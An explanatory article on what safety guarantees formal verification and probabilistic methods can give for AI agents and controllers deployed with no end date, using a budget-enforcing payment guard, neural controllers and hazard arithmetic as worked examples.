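# What safety guarantees are possible for AI systems deployed without an end date

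## What does it mean to guarantee safety with no end date?

A safety guarantee is a statement, backed by a proof or other evidence, that a system will not break a particular rule. Guarantees on manufactured goods usually cover a limited number of years, flights or charging cycles, but many AI systems are deployed with no such limit. An agent that answers customers or buys supplies may run for years and take billions of actions. It may keep learning during that time, and its owners may replace its code or its weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training, which determine what it does). Several fields bear on whether anyone can guarantee anything about such a system forever. The basic vocabulary comes from program verification, the branch of computer science that proves facts about what programs do.

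Early work in verification dealt with programs that start, compute an answer and stop. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, objected that this left out operating systems and similar programs, "for which halting is rather an abnormal situation". Such a program has no final answer to check, so its correctness has to be defined over the whole run. The same is true of an AI agent deployed without an end date.

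### A purchasing agent and its guard

Suppose an AI agent buys supplies for a company. Staff send it orders, and it looks for suppliers, compares prices and decides what to buy. It can pay only through a small program, the guard, which enforces a total budget of 1,000. The guard stores one number, the total spent so far. When the agent requests a payment, the guard adds the amount to that total. If the sum is at most 1,000, the guard pays and stores the sum as the new total. Otherwise, it refuses and leaves the stored total unchanged. The guard stays the same even if the agent learns or the company swaps in a newer model.

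A *state* is everything that a description of the system records at one moment. Here, that is the total spent, the orders waiting and the agent's latest request. A *step* takes the system from one state to the next. Pnueli's general definition of a system needs only a set of states, a starting state and a rule for which states can follow which. The rule may allow many successors to the same state, and for an AI agent it should, because nobody can predict what the agent will ask for next. A *trace* is the full sequence of states in one run. If the agent requests 400, 300, 350 and 250, and the request for 350 is refused, the totals in the trace are 0, 400, 700, 700 and 950.

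What counts as one step is a modelling choice that can affect whether the spending limit holds. Suppose the total stands at 900 and two requests for 100 arrive together. If the guard checks and updates the total in one indivisible step, it pays one request and refuses the other. If the machine performs the check and the update separately, both checks may read 900 and pass, and the company will have spent 1,100. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) deals with programs whose processes interleave in this way, and its worked example explicitly assumes that reading or setting a shared variable is indivisible.

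The *deployment horizon* is the number of steps, or the length of time, over which a guarantee has to hold. It is unbounded if nobody has fixed an end. The company will switch the agent off some day, but nobody can name the day in advance, so the guarantee has to hold however long the agent runs. Infinite traces are a convenient way to handle this. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) turns even a run that stops into an infinite trace by repeating its last state.

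### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider define a *property* as a set of traces, which one can think of as the acceptable ones. A system has the property if every trace it can produce belongs to the set, so it fails if it can produce even one unacceptable trace.

Lamport divided the properties worth proving into two types. A *safety property* states that something will not happen, and a *liveness property* states that something must happen. Alpern and Schneider's exact definitions depend on what can be determined from a finite log.

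"Total spending never exceeds 1,000" is a safety property. If a trace violates it, the total goes over at an identifiable step, and nothing that happens afterwards, such as a refund, can repair the violation. In general, P is a safety property if every trace σ outside P has a finite opening stretch σᵢ (its first i states) such that σᵢβ is outside P for every continuation β. An infinite trace therefore satisfies a safety property exactly when none of its finite opening stretches contains a violation, so guaranteeing the property for ever means guaranteeing it at every finite date, however late.

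A safety property can never require a system to get anything done. A guard that refused every payment would stay within the budget. The real guard would also stay within it once the total reached 1,000, by refusing every payment for the rest of the deployment.

"Every valid order is eventually placed" is a liveness property. (An order should count as valid only once the company has set aside the money for it. Otherwise, with 100 left and two orders of 100 waiting, no agent could place both within the budget.) A property P is a liveness property if every finite log α has some continuation β for which αβ is in P. An order that has waited three years is therefore not a violation, since the agent may still place it tomorrow. A finite log also can't show that the agent has complied. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) examines a requirement of the same form,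 that every request is eventually acknowledged, and finds that no finite observation settles it either way, because the next request may always go unanswered.

Customers usually want a task done by a deadline rather than "eventually", and adding a deadline changes the type of the requirement. "The agent places every valid order within 24 hours" can be refuted with a timestamped log, because an order still unplaced after 24 hours is a permanent violation. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, traced this to the fact that time keeps moving, which gives a response within a fixed time many characteristics of a safety property. Whoever writes the contract can often turn a liveness requirement into a safety requirement by setting a deadline, though the system then has to meet it.

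"No purchase ever ends up harming anyone" is probably the requirement people care about most, but it is not a property of the agent's traces, even though it is worded like a safety property. The log records amounts, suppliers and orders. Suppose two companies run the same agent and each buys the same electric heater. One heater works for ten years, and the other starts a fire the following winter. The two logs can be identical, so no set of traces can include one and exclude the other. Expanding the state to include the heater, the wiring and the people in the room would make the absence of harm a safety property, but nobody could write down the rule for which states follow which. In practice, engineers substitute a requirement about something the log does record, such as "the agent never buys from a supplier outside the approved list". A proof can then show that the agent keeps to the list,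 but not how well the list protects people.

### Splitting a requirement in two

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. One example is "a manager eventually approves the supplier, and the agent pays the supplier nothing until then". The ban on early payment is a safety property, and the eventual approval is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

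The argument is short enough to give. Start from any property P.

1. Let S be the set of traces that no finite log rules out, meaning that every opening stretch of the trace could still continue into some trace in P. S is the smallest safety property that contains P.
2. Let L consist of P together with every trace outside S. A trace that lies in both S and L must then lie in P, so P is the intersection of the two.
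3. L is a liveness property. Take any finite log. If it can continue into a trace in P, that trace is in L. If it cannot, then all its continuations lie outside S, and so they are in L as well.

Alpern and Schneider express this in topological terms, with safety properties as the closed sets and liveness properties as the dense ones. In August 2026, Amjad and colleagues published a different proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program that mechanically checks every step. They start with the finite logs that are enough to settle a question. From these they show that every property is the union of one that can be confirmed from a finite log whenever it holds and one that can never be confirmed from a finite log. Taking complements then gives the theorem. The theorem was already accepted, but their work adds a library of machine-checked definitions that others can build on.

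Someone certifying a system can use the theorem to split a requirement into two halves, each with its own method of proof. The safety half needs an invariance argument, which shows that no step can break a condition that held before it. The liveness half needs a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever, such as the number of orders ahead of a given one in the queue. The split is useful because it matches each half to a method. Splitting a property is easy in itself, since Alpern and Schneider also show that, given at least two states, any property is the intersection of two liveness properties. The theorem applies to requirements and does not establish whether a given agent meets either half.

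### "Always" and "eventually"

Temporal logic, which Pnueli's paper brought to the verification of programs, supplies a compact notation for all this. "Always p" (written □p) holds at a point in a trace if p is true there and in every later state. "Eventually p" (written ◇p) holds if p is true there or in some later state. Users of PRISM, a program that computes the probability that a modelled system satisfies such formulas, type them as G and F. The agent's two requirements become:

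- □(total ≤ 1,000)
- □(a valid order arrives → ◇ the agent places it)

The order of nested operators matters a lot. "Always eventually the guard responds" allows infinitely many outages, as long as the guard comes back after each one. "Eventually always the guard responds" means that the outages stop for good at some point, possibly in the very distant future. A promise that a learning agent will at some point stop making mistakes for good has this "eventually always" form. By the definitions above, it is a liveness property, even though it sounds like safety, and no log can refute it, however many mistakes the log contains.

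### The forms a guarantee can take

So far, a system has had to satisfy its property on every trace. Many published guarantees mean something else, though they are often worded very similarly.

| Form of guarantee | What it promises about the agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| True on every trace, for ever | Whatever the agent requests, the total never exceeds 1,000. | Nothing, as far as the budget goes. |
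| True for ever with probability at least 1 − ε | With ε = 0.01, there is at least a 99% chance that the total never exceeds 1,000. | A given deployment may be the unlucky one, and may overspend on its first day. |
| A bound on the failure rate per step | At each request, if the total has stayed within 1,000 so far, the chance of going over is at most one in a million. | The risk over the whole deployment, which can mount up with the number of requests. |
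| True up to a fixed horizon | The total stays within 1,000 for the first 10,000 requests. | Everything from request 10,001 onwards. |
| True on long-run average | Averaged over the whole run, the guard answers within one second. | Any finite number of slow answers, including a week-long outage. |
| Any of these, on condition that named assumptions hold | The total never exceeds 1,000, provided that every payment passes through the guard. | Every case in which a payment goes round the guard. |

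The probabilistic forms describe the whole set of possible runs. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) gives the example "99% of the executions answer each request eventually", which cannot be true or false of any single run. A company with one agent has only one log, and whether or not that log contains an overspend, it cannot show whether the 99% figure was right.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call this kind of claim a hyperproperty, meaning a requirement on the set of traces taken together. Their examples include service agreements between companies and their computing suppliers. "The mean response time in each run is under one second" is a property of single traces. "The mean response time over all runs is under one second" is a hyperproperty, and a weaker promise. Suppose 100 customers each send the same number of requests, and 99 of them get answers in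 half a second while the other waits 20 seconds every time. The overall mean is about 0.7 seconds, so the supplier has kept the weaker promise even though the product is useless to one customer.

Even a guarantee that holds with probability 1 is weaker than one that holds on every trace. If a program tosses a fair coin forever, tails eventually turns up with probability 1, but the trace consisting only of heads is still possible.

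A fixed horizon is easy to overlook because the rest of the sentence may read like a permanent guarantee. In the PRISM manual, *The P operator* calls a property with a step bound "finite-horizon". Its example property holds if a variable reaches 4 within 7 time units with probability at least 0.98, regardless of what happens after the seventh unit.

*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) describes a "ghost monitor" that watches a run and tracks every value a quantity could still turn out to have. If the claim is that the longest response time is at most one second, the monitor can reject it as soon as one answer takes longer. But it can never reject an "at most" or "at least" claim about the average response time over an infinite run, so anyone hoping to enforce a limit on that average can't rely on it to detect a violation. The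 answers seen so far don't affect the long-run average. If a system takes ten seconds over each of its first million answers and half a second over every answer after that, its long-run average is half a second.

Conditions are where most of the fine print sits. The guard's own list would include at least these: every payment passes through it, nobody alters its code or its stored total, the check and the update happen in one step, and no request is for a negative amount. (A "payment" of −500 would lower the stored total and make room for 500 more.)

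Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, state a guarantee that combines several of the forms in the table. They study systems that random disturbances push about at every step, and they call a starting state safe for ever, at threshold ε, if

P(the state stays inside the safe region at every step) ≥ 1 − ε.

The probability of each disturbance is unknown, and there is only a finite sample of disturbances to learn from, so the guarantee needs a second number, the confidence 1 − δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, a correct certificate means that the system has at least a 99% chance of staying safe forever once deployed. The procedure can still issue a false certificate if the data collected before deployment happen to be misleading, but it does so for at most 5% of possible samples.

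Both numbers hold only under certain assumptions. The engineers must know the exact rule by which the system moves, and that rule must be continuous. The disturbances must stay within a known, bounded range, and every part of that range must have some chance of occurring. The disturbances must also be independent of one another and follow the same probability distribution for as long as the system runs.

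## How can a finite proof cover infinitely many steps?

Nobody can check an unbounded run one state at a time. A proof by induction avoids the problem by establishing a fact about a single step that is true wherever in the run the step falls. It needs a condition on states, called an *inductive invariant*, that meets three requirements. *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (2026) gives their usual names:

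1. Initiation: the condition holds in every starting state.
2. Consecution: if the condition holds in a state, it holds in every state that can come next.
3. Safety: no state that meets the condition is a bad one.

The condition holds at step 0 by initiation. It then holds at step 1 by consecution, therefore at step 2, and so on for every later step. Checking the proof means checking three implications, none of which depends on how long the system is deployed.

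### The guard's proof in full

So far the guard has paid as soon as it approved a request. Many real payments have two stages: the company sets money aside when it places an order, and the money leaves the account when the supplier ships. Suppose the guard therefore stores two numbers, the money spent (s) and the money reserved for open orders (r). Both start at 0. The guard performs two operations, and it accepts no negative amounts:

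- *Reserve x.* If s + r + x is at most 1,000, the guard adds x to r.
- *Settle x.* If x is at most r, the guard subtracts x from r and adds it to s.

It refuses every other request and changes nothing. The company wants s ≤ 1,000 at all times.

The requirement itself, s ≤ 1,000, cannot serve as the invariant. It holds at the start, but it fails consecution. When s = 900 and r = 500, the requirement holds, but the guard will settle the full 500 because that is no more than r. This raises s to 1,400.

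The guard is not faulty. It can never reach s = 900 and r = 500, because it would have had to approve reservations beyond the budget on the way. But "s ≤ 1,000" doesn't exclude that state, and the consecution check may assume nothing else. The remedy is to *strengthen* the condition until it excludes the troublesome states:

s + r ≤ 1,000 and r ≥ 0

This version passes every check.

- At the start, s + r = 0 and r = 0.
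- After a reservation, the new sum is s + r + x, which the guard has just compared with 1,000. Since x is not negative, r does not fall.
- After a settlement, the sum is (s + x) + (r − x), the same as before. Since x was at most r, the new r is at least 0.
- After a refusal, both numbers are unchanged.
- In any state that meets the condition, s ≤ 1,000 − r ≤ 1,000, so the company is within budget.

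Both halves are needed. The operations also preserve "s + r ≤ 1,000" by itself, but that would not prove that the budget holds, because s = 1,200 and r = −200 satisfy it.

This proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its purchases. The checks cover every amount in every order, so the budget is equally safe with a shrewd buyer, a broken one or one that an attacker has taken over. The company can swap in a new model without redoing the proof, but changes to the guard need new checks. For example, if the company adds an operation that cancels a reservation, the proof needs another case (cancelling x, where x is at most r, lowers the sum and leaves r at 0 or above). If any new operation fails its case, the guarantee no longer holds.

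### Where invariants come from

Every safe system has an inductive invariant, namely the set of all states it can reach. That set contains the starting states, every step from a reachable state leads to another reachable state, and none of these states is bad. But the set may have no short description. Proving safety then requires finding a larger invariant that is simple enough to write down and still contains no bad state.

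Engineers who verify computer chips add lemmas, which are extra facts that form an inductive invariant when combined with the requirement. *Large Lemma Miners* (2025) tests language models as a source of these lemmas. The models can be useful even if they are unreliable, because a solver can check initiation and consecution for each suggestion, so a bad lemma wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof.

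Another technique, k-induction, assumes that the condition has held for several steps in a row rather than just one. It often saves the work of finding lemmas, but it would not prove "s ≤ 1,000" without one. From s = 900 and r = 500, the guard could refuse any number of oversized requests, leaving s at 900, before a settlement pushed s above 1,000.

### Barrier certificates

Temperatures and positions vary continuously, and for such systems engineers usually express the invariant through a function B that gives every state a score. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, state the conditions for systems that move in steps. Let f(x, u) be the state that follows x under input u. B is a *barrier certificate* if there are thresholds γ ≤ δ < η such that:

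- B(x) ≤ γ for every starting state x
- B(x) ≥ η for every unsafe state x
- whenever B(x) ≤ δ, also B(f(x, u)) ≤ δ for every possible input u

These are the same three requirements, because the states with B ≤ δ include all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and no step leads out of them. If the guard uses only whole units and r is never negative, it fits this pattern with B = s + r, γ = 0, δ = 1,000 and η = 1,001.

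For a continuous example, let x be how many degrees warmer a tank is than the room. Each minute the tank loses a tenth of that difference and a heater adds u degrees, where u is between 0 and 2, so the next value of x is 0.9x + u. The tank starts with x at 20 or below and is unsafe when x reaches 25. Take B(x) = x, γ = δ = 20 and η = 25. If x is at most 20, the next value is at most 18 + 2 = 20, so x never reaches 25 under any heater controller.

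Because the third condition covers every input, the states with B ≤ δ form a robust invariant set. The argument requires a firm limit on what the heater can add. Barrier certificates were first developed for deterministic systems, according to Wu and colleagues. Researchers later extended them to systems with random disturbances, where the guarantee is usually probabilistic.

In continuous time there is no next state, so the condition concerns the rate at which B changes. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, work with *control barrier functions*, which reverse the sign: the region to stay in is where B ≥ 0. In every state of that region, at least one available action must achieve

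dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the region, B may fall quickly. As B approaches 0, the permitted rate of fall shrinks to nothing, so the system cannot cross the edge. A control barrier function proves only that a safe action always exists, and the controller still has to choose it. The guard's proof is stronger in this respect, because it holds for every choice the agent could make.

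### Neural networks inside a control loop

A neural controller is a network, here with fixed weights, that receives the current state and outputs an action at each step. One way to analyse it is to compute which states the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) does this over several steps for a quadrotor with six state variables and a controller with two hidden layers of 32 units. Each step requires an approximation, and the errors compound, so this approach works only for a finite number of steps. The inductive alternative is to find a property of a single network decision that is enough to preserve an invariant, then prove that property for every permitted input.

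Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, did this for a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Every 12 hours it receives the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose. The single-decision fact is

current concentration + the new dose's peak contribution ≤ the safe limit

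which has the same form as the guard's s + r ≤ 1,000. Marabou, a solver for neural networks, proves it for all inputs in the clinical range. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, then handles the induction over doses. By the time the next dose is due, every earlier dose has passed its peak, so its contribution can only fall. The total therefore stays under the limit for any number of doses.

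The theorem applies to a simplified model that treats the body as a single well-mixed volume. Its running total counts only the doses the controller gives and omits any drug already in the blood at the start, which could matter for a patient who begins near the limit. Sirman and colleagues add that Rocq accepts Marabou's answer as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof. They did not evaluate how well the network treats patients, and a controller that gave almost no drug would satisfy the same theorem.

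In some fields, engineers can reuse an existing safety proof. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, started with rules for aircraft collision avoidance that earlier researchers had proved safe with no time limit. The rules permit several actions in most situations, and a network that follows them is also safe if it chooses only permitted actions in every state covered by the invariant. The team checked collision-avoidance networks with 270 units each, for encounters with an aircraft in level flight, and split the problem into eight cases according to the previous advice to the pilot. Two cases were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe. In one failure, the network's advice switches from climbing to descending, and a near-collision follows six seconds later. When the other aircraft was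 not in level flight, the team found failures even in the two cases that had passed.

Where no proven rules exist, researchers can train a second network to serve as the barrier function. Training does not guarantee that the conditions hold, so researchers must still verify them over the whole region. Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into small pieces, compute linear bounds on the network's value and slope in each piece, and subdivide any piece where the bounds are too loose to show whether the conditions hold. On a desktop computer with a modest graphics card, the method verified a barrier network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in 145 seconds, while a general-purpose solver ran out of time. Another benchmark took more than three million pieces and 36 minutes. All the systems had only a few state variables, and the number of pieces tends to grow exponentially as variables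 are added.

Alavi and colleagues avoid this growth for *monotone* systems, in which raising any part of the state or input never lowers any part of the next state. Road traffic is an example, because more cars now never means fewer cars later. Suppose also that the only danger is having too much of something, and that B never falls when the state rises. Then every state in a box is at or below the box's top corner, and the successors of those states are at or below the corner's successor. If the top corner passes the test, the whole box does. The method certified a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators in 13 minutes with 13,666 simulator queries. On a smaller benchmark, both methods they compared it with failed in three or more dimensions. However, 13,659 is the size of the system being controlled, and the method assumes monotonicity without checking it.

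The results for networks without such structure are far smaller. Teuber and colleagues note that some tools can handle networks with hundreds of thousands of units when the question concerns a tiny part of the input space, such as small changes to one image. Proving an invariant requires an answer for every state it covers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still describe neural network verification as an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. They also report that many solvers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, and for inputs very close to a limit the rounding can change the verdict. An engineer can allow for this by requiring every step to end slightly inside the boundary.

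In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) propose checking a neural certificate while the system runs, and only for states it could reach soon. This takes much less computation, but the guarantee no longer covers an unlimited horizon.

These methods can't be applied to a purchasing agent built on a large language model, because the agent has billions of weights and nobody can write down how suppliers, websites and staff will respond to it. The guard's proof works because it requires a transition rule only for the guard and treats everything the agent does as arbitrary input.

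### Proving that something eventually happens

The falling quantity in a liveness proof is called a *ranking function*. It assigns each state a whole number, never below 0, and this number keeps falling as the system moves from state to state until the system reaches its goal.

If the rank is an order's place in the agent's queue, the proof fails when rush orders can jump ahead, because the rank could then rise as often as it falls. It also fails if the agent stops. Proofs of liveness therefore usually include a *fairness* assumption. Weak fairness means that an action that stays possible without interruption eventually happens. This doesn't guarantee that the agent will order from a supplier whose website keeps going down and coming back, because each outage makes ordering impossible for a while. The proof then needs strong fairness, which means that an action that becomes possible again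 and again eventually happens.

The guard example shows why these assumptions matter. Suppose the agent reserves all 1,000 for goods that the suppliers never ship. The invariant still holds, but the guard refuses every further reservation forever. To prove that the money eventually becomes available, the company has to assume that suppliers always ship or cancel in the end, which is itself a liveness property. A safer design has the guard cancel any reservation after 30 days, so that the proof relies on a working clock instead of on the suppliers.

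In continuous systems, the counterpart of a ranking function is a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that decreases as the system approaches its target. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a small network that holds an iron ball at a set height, and a solver confirms that the quantity decreases throughout a region around the target. Larger networks are harder to verify, and *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) identifies verification as the main challenge. A continuous quantity can halve every second without ever reaching zero, so these proofs typically establish that the system gets arbitrarily close to the target. Proving that it does so by a deadline also requires a minimum rate of decrease.

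### Which requirements can become invariants

An invariant is a condition on one state at a time, but it can express rules about the past if the guard records enough history.

| Requirement | What the guard records | Invariant |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a supplier only after a manager has approved it. | Suppliers ever approved, suppliers ever paid | Every paid supplier is among the approved ones. |
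| The agent never pays the same invoice twice. | Number of payments for each invoice | No number exceeds 1. |
| The agent sends at most 100 messages a day. | The date, messages sent that day | The count is at most 100. |
| After an alarm, no money leaves until a person resets it. | Whether the alarm is on, total spent when it began | While the alarm is on, the total has not changed. |

All four concern events that a guard can observe and refuse. "The agent never misleads a supplier" does not, even if the guard records every message, because whether a message misleads depends on what is true and on how the supplier will understand it. Nobody has a formula for either, and Teuber and colleagues point out that "one can only provide formal guarantees for something one can describe formally".

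The requirement "The agent's messages never give away the highest price we would pay" fails for another reason. Each message may be harmless on its own, yet a supplier may learn that price from when the agent stops haggling. Checking whether the messages depend on the price requires comparing runs in which the price differs. The requirement is therefore a hyperproperty, and no condition on single states can capture it.

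A rule that does fit may still fail to serve its purpose. A company might require approval for any purchase above 200 and prove that the guard enforces this on every trace. The agent could still buy a 300 machine without approval, as two parts at 150 each. If the guard also records each supplier's total for the day, it can block that purchase, but the agent could buy the parts from two suppliers.

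## What happens when every step carries some risk?

An inductive invariant rules out failure at every step, but for many requirements, the most anyone can show is that failure at any given step is unlikely. Suppose the company also wants its agent never to email a customer's bank details to a supplier, and relies on a filter that catches almost all such emails. Each email then carries a small risk, and those risks add up over a deployment with no end date.

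### How risks accumulate

Let hₜ be the hazard at step t, meaning the chance of failure at that step given that no failure has happened before. The chance of getting through n steps is

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) ⋯ (1 − hₙ)

The steps don't have to be independent, because each hazard is already conditional on survival up to that point.

Suppose an agent takes a million actions a day and each action has a one-in-a-million chance of failure. The chance of a first day without a failure is about 37%, and the chance of ten days without one is about 0.005%. For a 99% chance of ten years without a failure, the risk per action would have to be below about three in a trillion.

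The chance of surviving for ever is the limit of the product as n grows. If no single hazard equals 1, this limit is above zero exactly when the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is finite. The proof has two halves:

- Suppose the sum is infinite. Since 1 − h is never more than e^(−h), the product is at most e^(−(h₁ + … + hₙ)), which goes to zero.
- Suppose the sum is finite. Then after some step the remaining hazards total less than one half. The chance of failing at any of those later steps is at most their sum, so a system that gets this far has at least an even chance of surviving for ever. Its chance of getting this far is a product of finitely many positive numbers, which is positive.

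A hazard that falls towards zero can still have an infinite sum, as the second row of this table shows.

| Hazard on day t | Clean for 10 days | Clean for 1,000 days | Clean for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every day | 90% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% on day 1, then halving daily | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The constant hazard looks best after ten days and worst after a thousand. A short trial would rank these systems in the wrong order.

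### Do the hazards of AI agents fall?

The simplest model of an AI agent on a long task assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an agent that hasn't yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of the task. Ord (2025) proposed this model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measuring task length by the time a human would need. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long.

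*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Ord has since concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on. The later analyses fit a Weibull curve, in which the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale and a κ below 1 means the hazard falls. In one of them, κ is between 0.6 and 0.9 for state-of-the-art models. Even if these fits are right, the chance of permanent success is still zero, because (t/s)^κ grows without limit. With κ = 0.6, an agent that has a 50% chance of surviving one hour has about a 6% chance of surviving ten hours and a 0.002% chance of surviving a hundred.

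Zhao shows that these curves cannot establish that any hazard declines during a task. Suppose half the agents in a fleet fail at a constant 10% a day and the other half at a constant 0.1%. The fleet's hazard starts at about 5%. By day 50 it is about 0.15%, although no agent has improved, because nearly all the less reliable ones have failed. Tasks of unequal difficulty have the same effect. In one simulation where every task had a constant hazard, the fitted κ was 0.53.

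There is also some evidence that steps get harder in longer tasks. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao doubled the number of steps requested and found lower accuracy on the steps shared by both versions. The longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop. A hazard measured on short tasks may therefore be too low for long ones. All these figures measure failure to complete a task correctly, which is often harmless, so they are weak evidence about the hazard of a safety violation.

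### Bounding the chance of ever failing

Engineers can sometimes bound the total risk without working out each hazard. As with the barrier certificates for deterministic systems, they use a function B that gives every state a score, but here they only need to control the score's average. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions*, set out the usual conditions:

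- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any state, the expected change in B is zero or negative.

A quantity that meets the last condition is a *supermartingale*. If all three conditions hold, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most B(x₀), the starting score. This follows from Ville's inequality, by which a non-negative supermartingale that starts at M₀ has at most an M₀/λ chance of ever reaching λ.

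*SCARCE* (2026) includes a short proof that the probability of ever failing is at most B(x₀). The proof freezes the score the first time it reaches 1. The frozen score still cannot rise on average, so its expected value after any number of steps is at most B(x₀). In the runs that have failed by then, the frozen score is at least 1. If more than a fraction B(x₀) of runs had failed, those runs alone would push the average above B(x₀). The bound doesn't depend on the number of steps, so it holds for ever.

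For example, let x be a machine's deviation from its correct setting in millimetres. At each step, the machine multiplies x by either 1.5 or 0.3, with equal probability. It starts with x = 0.01 and is unsafe once x reaches 1. The average factor is 0.9, so B(x) = x meets all the conditions and the chance of ever failing is at most 1%. No worst-case proof could show that the machine is safe, because enough increases in a row would take any positive x past 1.

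The risk in this example also falls over time. The expected deviation after T steps is 0.01 × 0.9^T, and by Ville's inequality the chance of any failure after that is at most the same number. After 100 steps, it is below three in ten million. *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a general method for continuous time. The method is to look for a certificate whose expected value shrinks exponentially, choose a time T after which the remaining risk is negligible, and then analyse only the period up to T.

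All of this depends on knowing the probabilities of the disturbances, which determine the averages. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) uses Ville's inequality again to check the certificate during operation. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1 and remains a supermartingale as long as the certificate's condition holds. If the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 100, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%.

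### Bounds that run out

The supermartingale condition is hard to meet. Santoyo and colleagues note that no supermartingale exists on a bounded set if the noise never dies away there. In the example above, the noise shrinks along with x, but most machines shake a little even at their correct setting.

A weaker condition lets the expected score rise by up to c at each step. The chance of failure within T steps is then at most

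B(x₀) + cT

With B(x₀) = 0.01 and c = 0.00001, the bound is 2% after 1,000 steps and 11% after 10,000. After 99,000 steps it reaches 100% and is no longer useful. A system that takes a million steps a day reaches that point in less than two and a half hours. Santoyo and colleagues obtain a better bound if the system also tends to drift back towards safety strongly enough. With the same figures, that bound would be about 63% after 99,000 units of time, but it also eventually approaches 100%.

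An empty bound does not prove that the system will fail, since a better certificate might exist. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) also calculates upper bounds on the chance of staying safe up to a given time. If the upper bound is low, there is no point in looking for a better certificate.

AI agents that use software tools also face this problem over long runs. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) certify a filter that sits between an agent and its tools. They reduce the agent's history to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has permission to write files, and use logs to estimate how each type of tool call changes these facts. They then calculate the risk as if the agent always chose the most dangerous call the filter permits,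 using the worst probabilities consistent with the logs. The resulting bound applies to any model behind the filter. In tests with seven controllers, six of them built on language models, no unsafe outcome occurred in 1,050 episodes.

However, the bound covers only tasks of at most T calls. The error from limited data can grow in proportion to T/√M, where M is the number of logged episodes, so a task ten times as long may need a hundred times as many logs for the same precision. The bound also rises by as much as Tη/2 if the chosen facts omit part of the history that can shift the probabilities of the next step by up to η. With η = 0.001, this adds up to 5 percentage points for a task of 100 calls and up to 100 points for 2,000 calls, at which point the bound guarantees nothing. The engineers also have to know every possible outcome of each call, and the environment must respond in the same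 way whichever model makes the call, which would not be true if a supplier learned to exploit one particular model.

### When permanent safety is possible at all

Sometimes no certificate could succeed, because the system is bound to fail. Take a machine with state x that moves at each step to

x′ = 0.5x + d

where d is a random disturbance. The machine is safe while x is between −3 and 3.

If d is always between −1 and 1, the next state is at most 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 from zero. The whole safe range is then a robust invariant set, so the machine stays safe forever.

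Suppose d can be anything from −2 to 2, with all values equally likely. Three consecutive disturbances of at least 1.95 take x out of the safe range wherever it starts. (From −3, three disturbances of exactly 1.95 lead to 0.45, 2.175 and 3.0375.) The chance of this is about two in a million for every three steps, whatever has happened before, so the machine eventually fails with probability 1. The true hazard is higher because many other sequences also take x out of the safe range.

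The machine is safe forever if the maximum disturbance is 1.5 or less. If the maximum rises to even 1.51, the machine is certain to fail eventually, though this may take a very long time.

Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, has no maximum size. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a single disturbance has at least a two-in-a-billion chance of pushing the machine out of the safe range from any safe state. At a million steps a day, the chance of staying in the safe range for ten years is therefore below 0.1%. *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) gives a general argument for systems with added Gaussian noise. The state can stay within a distance B of zero only if no disturbance is larger than 2B. If the chance of a larger one is ε at each step, the chance of avoiding it for K steps is (1 − ε)^K, which goes to zero as K grows. The paper therefore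 gives guarantees only over a finite horizon. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura, 2025) limits its guarantees to a finite horizon for the same reason.

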